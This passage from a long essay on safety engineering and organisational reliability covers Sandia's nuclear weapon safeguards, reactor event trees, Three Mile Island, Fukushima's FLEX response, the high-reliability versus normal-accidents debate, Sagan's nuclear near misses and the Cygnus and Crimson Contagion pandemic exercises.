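Stevens, the engineer who led Sandia's safety work in those years, explains where the numbers came from in his history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Earlier requirements had set a limit of one in a million without saying whether this applied to a weapon, a year or the whole stockpile. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have had about a 1% chance of an accidental explosion, which nobody in authority could have defended. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for the stockpile falls to one in 100,000. The limit for accidents assumes an accident has happened, so nobody has to estimate how often bombers crash.

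Such estimates had a poor record. Weaver describes a military study, apparently from the late 1950s, that estimated a one-in-five chance that a hydrogen bomb carried on an aircraft would go off by accident in any decade. The study put the chance for atomic bombs at 100%, but none went off by accident, so at least that figure was far too high.

Stevens dates the discussions of the criteria to 1967, the year before the Thule crash, so Wolfgang's account of the criteria as a response to the accidents is only partly right for Thule. Walske wrote that, based on informal talks with laboratory staff, he did not expect the new standards to add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

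No laboratory could confirm the new limits by testing. It would take three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to support a figure of one in a million under the rule of three. Sandia set up a department under Stevens to find another way, and he told his staff not to rely on arguments from probability. He had heard contractors claim failure rates below one in ten billion, for which no data could exist.

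His staff checked whether a computer could trace every way a weapon's circuits might fail. To avoid secrecy rules, they drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove with about as much switching as an early weapon. Even the stove had far too many failure paths for Sandia's fastest scientific computer to examine.

They also heated and damaged real components. They found that the plastic insulating a circuit board chars in a fire and then conducts electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that the wiring diagram showed as separate. Sandia found a related weakness in a weapon just entering production, recalled the five or so units already made, and added fuses.

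### Strong links and weak links

By mid-1969 Stevens's group had a design that depended much less on predicting accidents. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that set off the weapon and keeps out electricity from lightning, short circuits and damaged wiring. The arming signal passes through the barrier by way of a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that responds only to a complicated pattern of pulses. An accident is unlikely to produce this pattern, and the weapon does not store it. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe position.

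No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to work and that heat destroys early. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weak link fails at 300 degrees and the barrier and strong link at 600. A fire of 200 degrees harms none of them. At 400 degrees the weak link has failed and the weapon no longer works. At 800 degrees the barrier has failed too and stray current may get in, but the weapon is already disabled. The designers only need to know which part fails first, which they can find out by heating the parts, without knowing how a fire will start or how hot it will get.

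This works only if the parts heat up together. A fire on one side of the weapon might destroy the barrier before it reached a weak link on the other side, so designers must also consider layout. Protecting against a crash that crushes the weapon without burning it requires a different weak link. The design also makes the "always" half of the requirement slightly harder to meet, because a damaged strong link stays in its safe position even when somebody wants the weapon to work.

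Designers reach a failure rate of one in a million by combining safeguards. If each of two independent safeguards fails once in a thousand accidents, both fail together once in a million. Testing can support a rate of one in a thousand, since this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Wolfgang notes that testing directly for one in a million would use up far more parts than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons.

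As with programs written by separate teams, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Weaver admits that a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both safeguards, becomes harder to rule out as a design grows more complex. The evidence is therefore good for each safeguard's probability but weaker for the combined figure.

### Twenty years to reach half the stockpile

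The Air Force could stop its airborne patrols in a day, but the new hardware took much longer. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia started work on the hardware, only half the weapons in the stockpile had it.

Stevens records that when Sandia's senior managers heard a proposal in February 1974 to refit older bombs, opponents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. That November, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, asked the government in writing to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next decade. Until then, he wanted the affected weapons kept off quick-reaction alert unless national security absolutely required otherwise.

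The government responded mostly with further studies. Two of the officials responsible came to see an exhibit of burned and crushed components, which Stevens said made them angry. By 1990 Sandia had given its briefing to about 5,000 people.

An independent panel reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that serious problems had gone unattended although people had known of them for at least a decade. Money had gone first to new weapons, while old ones stayed in service awaiting replacement. The panel saw no technical reason for the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that officials had assured the Senate that every weapon was now safe, but that the laboratory directors' testimony undercut this assurance. The government took one type of missile off its alert bombers.

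No weapon had ever exploded by accident, so the existing switches seemed good enough and delay was easy to defend. A refit would also cost money and might reduce reliability. Stevens's department could advise and persuade, but it had no role in certifying that a weapon was safe. The panel wanted "red teams" that would challenge each design and could take an unresolved dispute as far as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. Sandia National Laboratories now gives its safety assessors separate funding and a separate chain of management.

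Much of the improvement in safety eventually came from retiring older weapons. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, wrote that every weapon the United States planned to keep was by then fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. He was arguing against paying for new designs, so he had a reason to stress this, but Weaver also describes a stockpile that became safer mainly as new types replaced old ones. The delay caused another problem after the laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. When engineers began refurbishing a warhead in the mid-2000s, they had to track down the reasons for safety choices their predecessors had made.

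### How an event tree works

Reactor engineers have relied more on probability than Stevens did. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it will melt within hours. The engineers' probabilistic risk assessments use event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in a melted core.

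Here is a small tree with invented numbers. A plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A pump driven by the reactor's steam can then cool the core, but it fails 5% of the time. If the pump works, the staff still have to restore power before the batteries that control it run down, and the staff fail to do this 10% of the time.

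| Path after losing the grid | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diesel works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Safe |
| No diesel; pump works; power restored | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.0000171 | Safe |
| No diesel; pump works; power not restored | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.0000019 | Melts |
| No diesel; pump fails | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.0000010 | Melts |

The two bad paths add up to 0.0000029 a year, or one melted core in about 345,000 years.

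If one diesel failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other diesel, such as contaminated fuel, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, and a core melt is expected once in about 59,000 years. Now suppose the engineers made the kind of omission that worried Weinberg, by overlooking a flood that comes once in 10,000 years and disables everything in the tree. The flood alone adds 0.0001 a year to the chance of a core melt, 34 times the original total.

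Event trees are still useful for comparing the risks that engineers have thought of. Rasmussen's 1975 study concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, a small leak and human error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve at the top of the cooling system opened to release pressure, both as intended. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

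A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. When the light went out, the operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed. Over a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and none of them identified the leak.

The emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level normally rises and falls with the amount of water in the system, but a leak at the top of the tank made it rise while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps.

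Someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak after more than two hours. By then the top of the core was dry, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

An ordinary event tree has one branch for emergency pumps that work and another for pumps that fail. At Three Mile Island the pumps worked, but the operators turned them down. President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. It put much of the blame on their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

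In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was at low power, and they found the leak in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging new instructions for operators, but the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

### From diagnosis to symptoms

Before 1979, emergency procedures at nuclear plants usually required operators to first identify the accident, such as a coolant leak or a broken steam pipe, and then follow the instructions for it. If they guessed wrong, or if two things had failed together, they could end up following the wrong instructions.

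After the accident the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required every plant to rewrite its emergency procedures. The new ones had to work even when the operators did not know what had happened. At plants built by Westinghouse, operators now check six vital functions, in order of urgency:

| Function | What the operators check |
|---|---|
| Stopping the chain reaction | Is the reactor's nuclear power falling as it should? |
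| Core cooling | How hot is the water or steam leaving the core? |
| Heat removal | Are the steam generators getting enough water? |
| Reactor vessel | Is the vessel cooling too fast under high pressure? |
| Containment | Is pressure rising in the building? |
| Coolant supply | Is the pressuriser level normal? |

Each check leads to a colour, and red means the operators stop what they are doing and restore the function being checked. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have seen that the water was boiling by comparing its temperature with its pressure. Under the new procedures, boiling is reason enough to keep the emergency pumps running, whatever the pressuriser level and wherever the leak. The pressuriser level, which misled the operators in 1979, is now checked last.

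Diagnosis is still useful, because an operator who knows that a particular tube has burst can isolate it and avoid a lot of unnecessary trouble. Westinghouse plants have therefore kept procedures for recognised accidents and run the function checks alongside them. The industry also added an engineer to each shift to advise the operators without working the controls.

It is hard to say how much the new procedures have achieved. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another melted core, but by the rule of three, this is still compatible with a meltdown rate as high as one in about 1,300 reactor-years. The plants also improved their training and instruments in the same period. The reasoning behind the procedures is more convincing than their record, but it has an obvious weakness, which is that operators need working instruments to see the symptoms.

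### Fukushima and FLEX

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Its emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was designed for flooded nearly all of them, along with the switchgear and some of the batteries. This was the overlooked flood in the example above. In the dark control rooms, staff used car batteries to power the instruments. They pumped water into the reactors with fire engines, but three cores melted.

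The NRC ordered plants to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards. In March 2012 it also ordered them to prepare for the loss of power and normal cooling at every reactor on a site, whatever natural event had caused it. The industry's response, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first use whatever installed equipment still works, mainly batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then bring out portable pumps and generators, stored where an external disaster should not reach them. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver within 24 hours. A plant with two reactors generally keeps three sets of the essential portable equipment, in case one set is out of action.

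FLEX built on an earlier requirement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had required plants to be able to cool their fuel if they lost a large part of the site to fire or explosion, and the plants had bought some portable pumps to meet it.

Even an unreliable backup can be worth having. If staff connect the portable equipment in time in seven floods out of ten, flooding in the invented example melts a core about once in 33,000 years instead of once in 10,000. FLEX helps most with the events that engineers left out of the tree.

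The strongest reason to doubt FLEX is that no American plant is known to have depended on it to save a core. Plants can run a pump in the yard and time a crew laying the hoses, but these drills do not reproduce the conditions of an accident. At Fukushima, crews worked among debris and radiation, with aftershocks and fresh tsunami warnings. They had almost finished laying a cable to restore power when a hydrogen explosion at the first reactor damaged the cable. A later explosion wrecked hoses and fire engines. If the connection point for a pump has been destroyed, staff cannot rely on written procedures to decide what to do.

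FLEX also depends partly on foresight. Its first stage assumes that the batteries survive, and at Fukushima's first reactor they did not. The fuel there was uncovered within hours, before much portable equipment could have helped. The NRC also had to decide which floods and earthquakes the stored equipment must withstand. In 2019 it made FLEX a permanent requirement, but the commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposal that would have made plants protect the equipment against the newly reassessed hazards. The majority thought that the NRC could deal with these hazards plant by plant. The dissenters pointed out that the flood in Japan had been larger than the original design allowed for.

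### US reactor regulation since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. He wanted the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep old ones running within a year. He also told it to reconsider its basic assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to cut its outside advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum. A second order that day set up a faster route for test reactors under the Department of Energy, outside the NRC's normal licensing.

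Supporters of reform argue that slow and costly licensing has kept newer and possibly safer designs from being built. The complaint is reasonable, and the weapons laboratories' experience gives it some support, since their stockpile became safer largely through replacement. But a fixed deadline is more of a problem for a design with little operating history, because reviewers have fewer past failures to learn from and need time to work out how else it could fail.

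Neither order singles out FLEX. The most relevant instruction is to focus safety assessments on credible and realistic risks, with numerical thresholds where possible. Such a threshold saves effort on far-fetched accidents, but somebody has to estimate how often an event will happen before deciding that it falls below the threshold. The engineers at Fukushima had made such an estimate for tsunamis. Existing American plants already own their FLEX equipment, so if the NRC relaxed the rule, it would probably affect maintenance and drills first.

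## Whether an organisation can be reliable before its first catastrophe

Strong links, emergency procedures and portable pumps all depend on people to maintain them, notice trouble and act in time. Since the 1980s, two schools of social scientists have disagreed about whether an organisation can do this well enough to run a dangerous technology for decades without a catastrophe. One school began at the University of California, Berkeley, and studied organisations that seemed to have done so. The other follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however hard their operators try to prevent it.

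### A million settings without a lost aircraft

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started work in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they wanted to know how failure-prone organisations had avoided failure. They studied Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the grid and nuclear plant of a Californian electricity company, and came to call such organisations high-reliability organisations.

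The carriers had the most impressive record. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) explains how an aircraft lands by catching a cable with its hook. Separate teams below deck set four engines by hand so that the cables resist with the right force for that aircraft's weight. The cable can pull out the hook if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea if it is too light. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and half the officers leave every year.

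By the USS Enterprise's 250,000th landing, in April 1987, its teams had made about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. By the rule of three, that supports an error rate below three in a million. Experienced deck officers thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. Organisations often claim similar rates, but few have nearly as many trials to support them.

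Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings and react if one sounds wrong. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flights when he sees danger, and his superiors will not punish him if he is mistaken.

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced such observations to five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich restates in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). Members study small failures and near misses, and they treat a long spell without any as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to argue about what an event means. A few of them watch the whole operation at all times. They practise improvising. They let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it, regardless of rank.

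### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island. In his summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but together the failures produced a situation nobody had foreseen.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it arises from the design of the system, even if it is very rare. He traces such accidents to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect. It is tightly coupled when one failure leads quickly to the next, with no time or spare resources to correct it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear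 power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects small failures there to eventually combine and defeat the safeguards.

Perrow also doubted that such a system can have the right chain of command. It needs central control because it is tightly coupled, so events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole. But because it is also complex, it needs to leave decisions to the operators, who are close enough to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Rochlin and his colleagues thought the carriers had largely avoided this conflict. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing almost as equals, and seldom needed a superior to break a deadlock. Perrow saw no solution except a massive redesign, and wanted society to abandon, shrink or rebuild any system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

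By his own account, though, the theory applies to few well-known accidents. He attributes the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez spill to large, avoidable mistakes. Better habits might have prevented all four, so the two schools have little to disagree about in those cases.

### Strategic Air Command's files

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories by studying Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. It seemed likely to support the Berkeley school's theory, because it had money, discipline, constant training and plenty of backups, and had never caused an accidental nuclear war. Sagan worked out what each theory predicted about such an organisation, then searched formerly classified archives for near misses, events that could have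 become catastrophes but did not.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* documents a lot of dangerous incidents, many from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Bombers strayed into the Soviet warning network, and officers tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), drawing on the book, describes how crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California armed the other test missiles for war but launched one Atlas missile on a test scheduled before the crisis. Soviet observers could not have known that it was only a test.

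Near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test recording when a satellite came over the horizon from the direction of Cuba, according to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*. Alan Phillips, whose list of such mishaps for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows Sagan where accounts differ, adds that the radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The alarm ended when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

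In November 1979 the warning centre's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers held an emergency conference, missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that six minutes later satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and that a technician had put a training tape into an operational computer.

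Officials could explain each alarm by its immediate cause, a confused operator in 1962 and the wrong tape in 1979. Because both alarms ended safely, officials could also present them as proof that the checks worked. After the second alarm the Air Force moved its tests to a separate facility. This was a real correction, but it came 17 years after a test recording was first mistaken for an attack. Seven months after the 1979 alarm, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, a fault that moving the tests did not address. In September 1980 a Titan missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, recounts that the Secretary of the Air Force told the press the Titan was still "a perfectly safe system to operate".

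Sagan also re-examined the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule, which most people remembered as an accident with weapons, and treated it as a near miss in the warning system. As Phillips explains, the United States had three ways to tell whether an attack had destroyed its early-warning radar at Thule: a radio link, detectors that would register a nuclear explosion, and a bomber in the air nearby that could report by its own radio if the link failed for a reason other than an attack. But the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs, and it crashed about seven miles from the base. If one of them had exploded closer to the base, which was unlikely, the link would have gone dead, the detectors would have signalled an explosion and the bomber would have been silent, just as in a Soviet attack.

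Perrow reports that Sagan found the Berkeley theory inadequate. Training had often been ineffective, units had protected their own interests, and officers had failed to learn from accidents or had learned the wrong thing. In the closing passage, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the military had been less successful at safety than the public knew, but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetent people.

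### The Berkeley reply

La Porte answered in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He and his colleagues had described organisations that worked unusually well, but had never promised that good habits would prevent every accident. His side can also point out that in all Sagan's stories, somebody waited for the predicted minute of impact or checked the screens against satellite data, and nobody launched a missile. The Berkeley researchers had admired aircraft carrier crews for the same practice of checking one source against another.

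Sagan's best evidence is that the warning centre failed to learn. If it had studied its small failures closely, it would have separated test data from live warnings soon after 1962. The Berkeley school can reply that the centre must have lacked the right habits, but if researchers call an organisation highly reliable only until something goes wrong, no accident can count against their theory. Karlene Roberts concedes that most research in the field still picks its organisations by their good records. One of her early definitions counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any hazardous business still in operation would meet this definition.

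Perrow's theory is equally hard to refute. It predicts rare accidents but not when they will happen, so a few decades without one would be only weak evidence against it.

### Practising landings and practising wars

Aircraft carriers are a doubtful model for an organisation facing an untestable hazard, because their crews train by doing the dangerous work itself. Rochlin and his colleagues write that when jets and angled decks arrived after 1946, there was "no other place to practice it but at sea". After a refit, a carrier's crew spends weeks handling single aircraft before building up to a full deck. The Navy once cut this training by two weeks to save money, and the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

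They also predicted that the Soviet navy, which was then fitting out a large carrier, would need several training cycles of two or three years each and that, unless it was remarkably lucky, some of its men would die while it learned. The Berkeley school therefore expected a newcomer to become reliable only after fatal accidents. Roberts likewise says that every organisation in the study took many years to reach the standard she saw. The first American air traffic controllers, for example, pushed weights around on maps and had no direct radio contact with pilots.

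Dietterich reports that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. He would like organisations that use AI to adopt such practices before a disaster. He thinks nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot reach high reliability. He gives the example of face recognition in police body cameras, because an officer in a gunfight has no time to sort out false matches.

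Dulac and his colleagues think the carriers were an easy case for another reason. In peacetime, officers can divert an aircraft or cancel the day's flying in bad weather, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. Air traffic controllers get the same benefit by keeping aircraft miles apart. By Perrow's definitions both systems are loosely coupled, so their good records would fit his theory as well as Berkeley's. Rochlin and his colleagues, by contrast, thought the carriers worked closer to the limit than anything else they had studied. But Dulac's group has a point about goals, because landing aircraft safely is most of a carrier's job in peacetime, while in a war its captain also has to hit targets on time.

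Strategic Air Command's crews could practise loading bombs, maintaining missiles and answering alarms every day, and the Berkeley habits would have helped with all of it. But they could not practise recognising a real attack, because there had never been one. Every alarm was false, so they learned to doubt alarms. That probably helped in 1979, but it would have been the wrong lesson in a real attack. Reactor crews can similarly learn from plenty of small faults during ordinary running, but few of those faults resemble the first minutes of a core meltdown.

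Good safety habits can also lapse quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003), two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain did not do so, and the submarine went from high reliability to low within hours.

### Adding another safeguard

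The Berkeley school lists backups among the things that make an organisation reliable, while Perrow and Sagan suspect that backups can make it more dangerous. How much a backup reduces the chance of failure depends mostly on how likely a single cause is to disable both the backup and the system it is meant to replace.

The weapon designers reached their figure of one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of two independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake in the manual that both teams use. Shared causes then disable both safeguards with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The other failures still coincide by chance, with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081. The total is 0.00010081, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times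 the designers' figure.

| Invented case | Chance of an accident per demand | One in |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards, independent | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| Two safeguards, 10% of failures shared | 0.0001008 | 9,900 |
| Three safeguards, 10% shared by all three | 0.0001000 | 10,000 |
| Two safeguards, 1% shared | 0.0000110 | 91,000 |
| Three safeguards, 10% shared, and the third itself causes an accident once in 50,000 demands | 0.0001200 | 8,300 |

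In the second case, adding a third safeguard improves safety by less than 1%, because whatever disables the first two will also disable the third. Removing nine-tenths of the shared causes of failure makes the original two safeguards about nine times safer. The carriers had already worked to reduce shared causes. The teams that set the cable engines sat in different compartments, so only the control tower could get all the settings wrong at once, and the Navy put extra checks there.

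In the last row, the third safeguard does more harm than good. Something similar happened at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The crash at Thule was nearly a second example.

Sagan set out the argument in general form in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Extra safeguards make a system more complex and give it new ways to fail. They also spread responsibility, so that each person relies on the next. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, illustrates this with the two American fighter pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the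 identification, but he had no clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. Sagan also worries that people who feel better protected will take bigger risks. A plant manager with a third pump may run the reactor harder, and if this doubles the number of demands on the safeguards, they must be half as likely to fail each time to keep the risk the same.

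These effects are real, but nobody has shown how large they usually are. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Shared failures and reliance on colleagues could each make the extra guards counterproductive, but bolder behaviour alone could not. Different modelling assumptions might reverse this result. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, knew of some evidence from interviews that a larger guard force had caused problems at certain American plants. But he observed, and Sagan accepted, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

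Dulac and colleagues think Perrow became too pessimistic because redundancy was the only remedy he considered. Designers can also use a less dangerous material, remove needless connections between parts, or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them, and such changes often make a system simpler. Some safeguards, such as lifeboats, help regardless of what caused the accident. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but reach a more hopeful conclusion, and I see no reason why an organisation should not both simplify its equipment and train its staff in the Berkeley habits.

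### Reading a near miss

An organisation that cannot rehearse a catastrophe can still study its near misses. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) argues that organisations ignored warnings before many disasters, and that a good system for learning from incidents could bridge the gap between normal accident theory, under which disasters are inevitable in complex systems, and high-reliability theory, under which organisations can prevent them.

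Counting near misses is not enough to show that an organisation is reliable. Suppose an organisation has had ten in 20 years, and all of them ended safely. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next one will end in catastrophe could still be as high as 26%. At one near miss every two years, that allows up to 0.13 catastrophes a year. The rule of three, applied to 20 years without a catastrophe, gives almost the same limit (3/20, or 0.15 a year), so the count adds almost nothing to what the organisation already knew from having had no catastrophes.

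Investigators learn from a near miss by working out what kept it from becoming a catastrophe. In 1979, the satellites, which did not depend on the computer that held the tape, showed within minutes that the attack was false. Engineers could retest that check at any time. In 1962, the other radars were off, and the officers learned that the attack was false only because Tampa had not been hit. Recording both events as harmless false alarms would obscure how much less protection there was in 1962.

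Sometimes only luck prevents a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing each time. In several other accidents he describes, people were spared because it was night or a Saturday, or because few of them lived nearby. A company that takes such an escape as evidence that its safety systems work will become more confident when it should become less confident.

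Perrow also points out that when investigators find conditions A and B at an accident, they usually blame A and B without visiting plants that had both conditions but no accident. Such a visit might reveal a condition C that made the difference. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, offered this kind of comparison. An investigator who asked what would have happened there at full power could have foreseen most of the later accident.

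The answer also depends on who investigates. Perrow notes that investigators usually blame the operators first, because retraining an operator costs much less than redesigning a plant. People who expect blame will report less. The carriers dealt with this by not punishing sailors who stopped flights without good reason. But Rochlin and his colleagues mention in a note that crews did not record wrong cable settings that somebody corrected in time. Those were probably the most common near misses on the ship, and a rise in their number would have shown that the teams were making more mistakes and relying more on the people listening in.

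## What exercises can and cannot rehearse

An organisation may go for years without a near miss and cannot choose what it will learn from the next one, but it can arrange an exercise. The organisers choose a scenario and feed the players a series of events, such as a call from a hospital that has run out of beds. The players decide what to do, and observers write down what goes wrong. Somebody then turns the notes into recommendations, which the organisation should carry out.

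An exercise can fail at any of these steps, and usually nobody learns which one because the disaster never comes. No nuclear attack followed Operation Alert, for example. Pandemic planning offers better evidence. Britain held a large pandemic exercise in 2016 and the United States did in 2019. COVID-19 reached both countries early in 2020, and a British public inquiry has since examined the planners' papers.

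### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. The players faced the seventh week of an invented "swan flu" pandemic that would infect up to half the British population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published exercise report, more than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, where an area's public services plan together for emergencies. Most worked at their usual desks by telephone and email, and ministers attended mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

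The observers thought the command structure was sound, but concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some of them relied on organisations that no longer existed. Local services could not deal with the number of dead or all the patients that hospitals meant to send to social care. The report listed 22 lessons.

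In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of events that began with a discussion inside HHS in January 2019 and ended with the main exercise on 13 to 16 August (City of Chicago, 2019). Crimson Contagion involved 12 states and all ten federal health regions, according to *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*, a page by IEM, the contractor that supplied the data.

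In the scenario, travellers carried a new influenza from China, and play began 47 days into the outbreak. *Crimson Contagion*, an unofficial summary of the draft report, reports a projected 110 million Americans infected, 7.7 million hospitalised and 586,000 dead. The government had too little money for a severe influenza pandemic, and players were unsure what each federal agency was responsible for and what information to pass on.

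### Choosing the scenario

Influenza was a sensible choice for both countries. It had caused several pandemics in the previous century, and British scientists still consider it the biggest predictable threat of its kind. Starting Cygnus in the seventh week was also reasonable, since the organisers had only three days and wanted to see services under the greatest strain. But the late start gave the players no chance to stop the disease from spreading. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) includes a ministerial statement that Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, or to consider other kinds of pandemic.

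Eight months before Cygnus, health officials held a much smaller exercise called Alice. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The players discussed testing, protective equipment and quarantine, and asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

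Before Covid-19, British officials had rehearsed an outbreak of 50 cases and a pandemic that would infect half the country, but not the stage in between, when a new disease is spreading fast and a government might still contain it. Hallett (2024) found in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had looked at the two exercises together and asked how to slow such a disease.

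A vivid scenario can narrow preparation because people remember the problems they have just struggled with. They may also overestimate its likelihood because they can picture it. After Cygnus, a committee of ministers asked officials to plan for different kinds of pandemic and consider more radical ways to control transmission. The officials' work plan covered hospital surges, social care, excess deaths and staff absence, all of which had come up in the exercise, but left out both of the ministers' requests. The exercise probably influenced this choice, though existing policy did too. Britain's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was about influenza, although it was meant to be adaptable.

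By June 2023 the official British death toll from COVID-19 was over 225,000, within the range the planners had used in Cygnus, although those deaths came over three years. The realistic estimate was of limited use because participants had not practised mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns.

### Events and decisions

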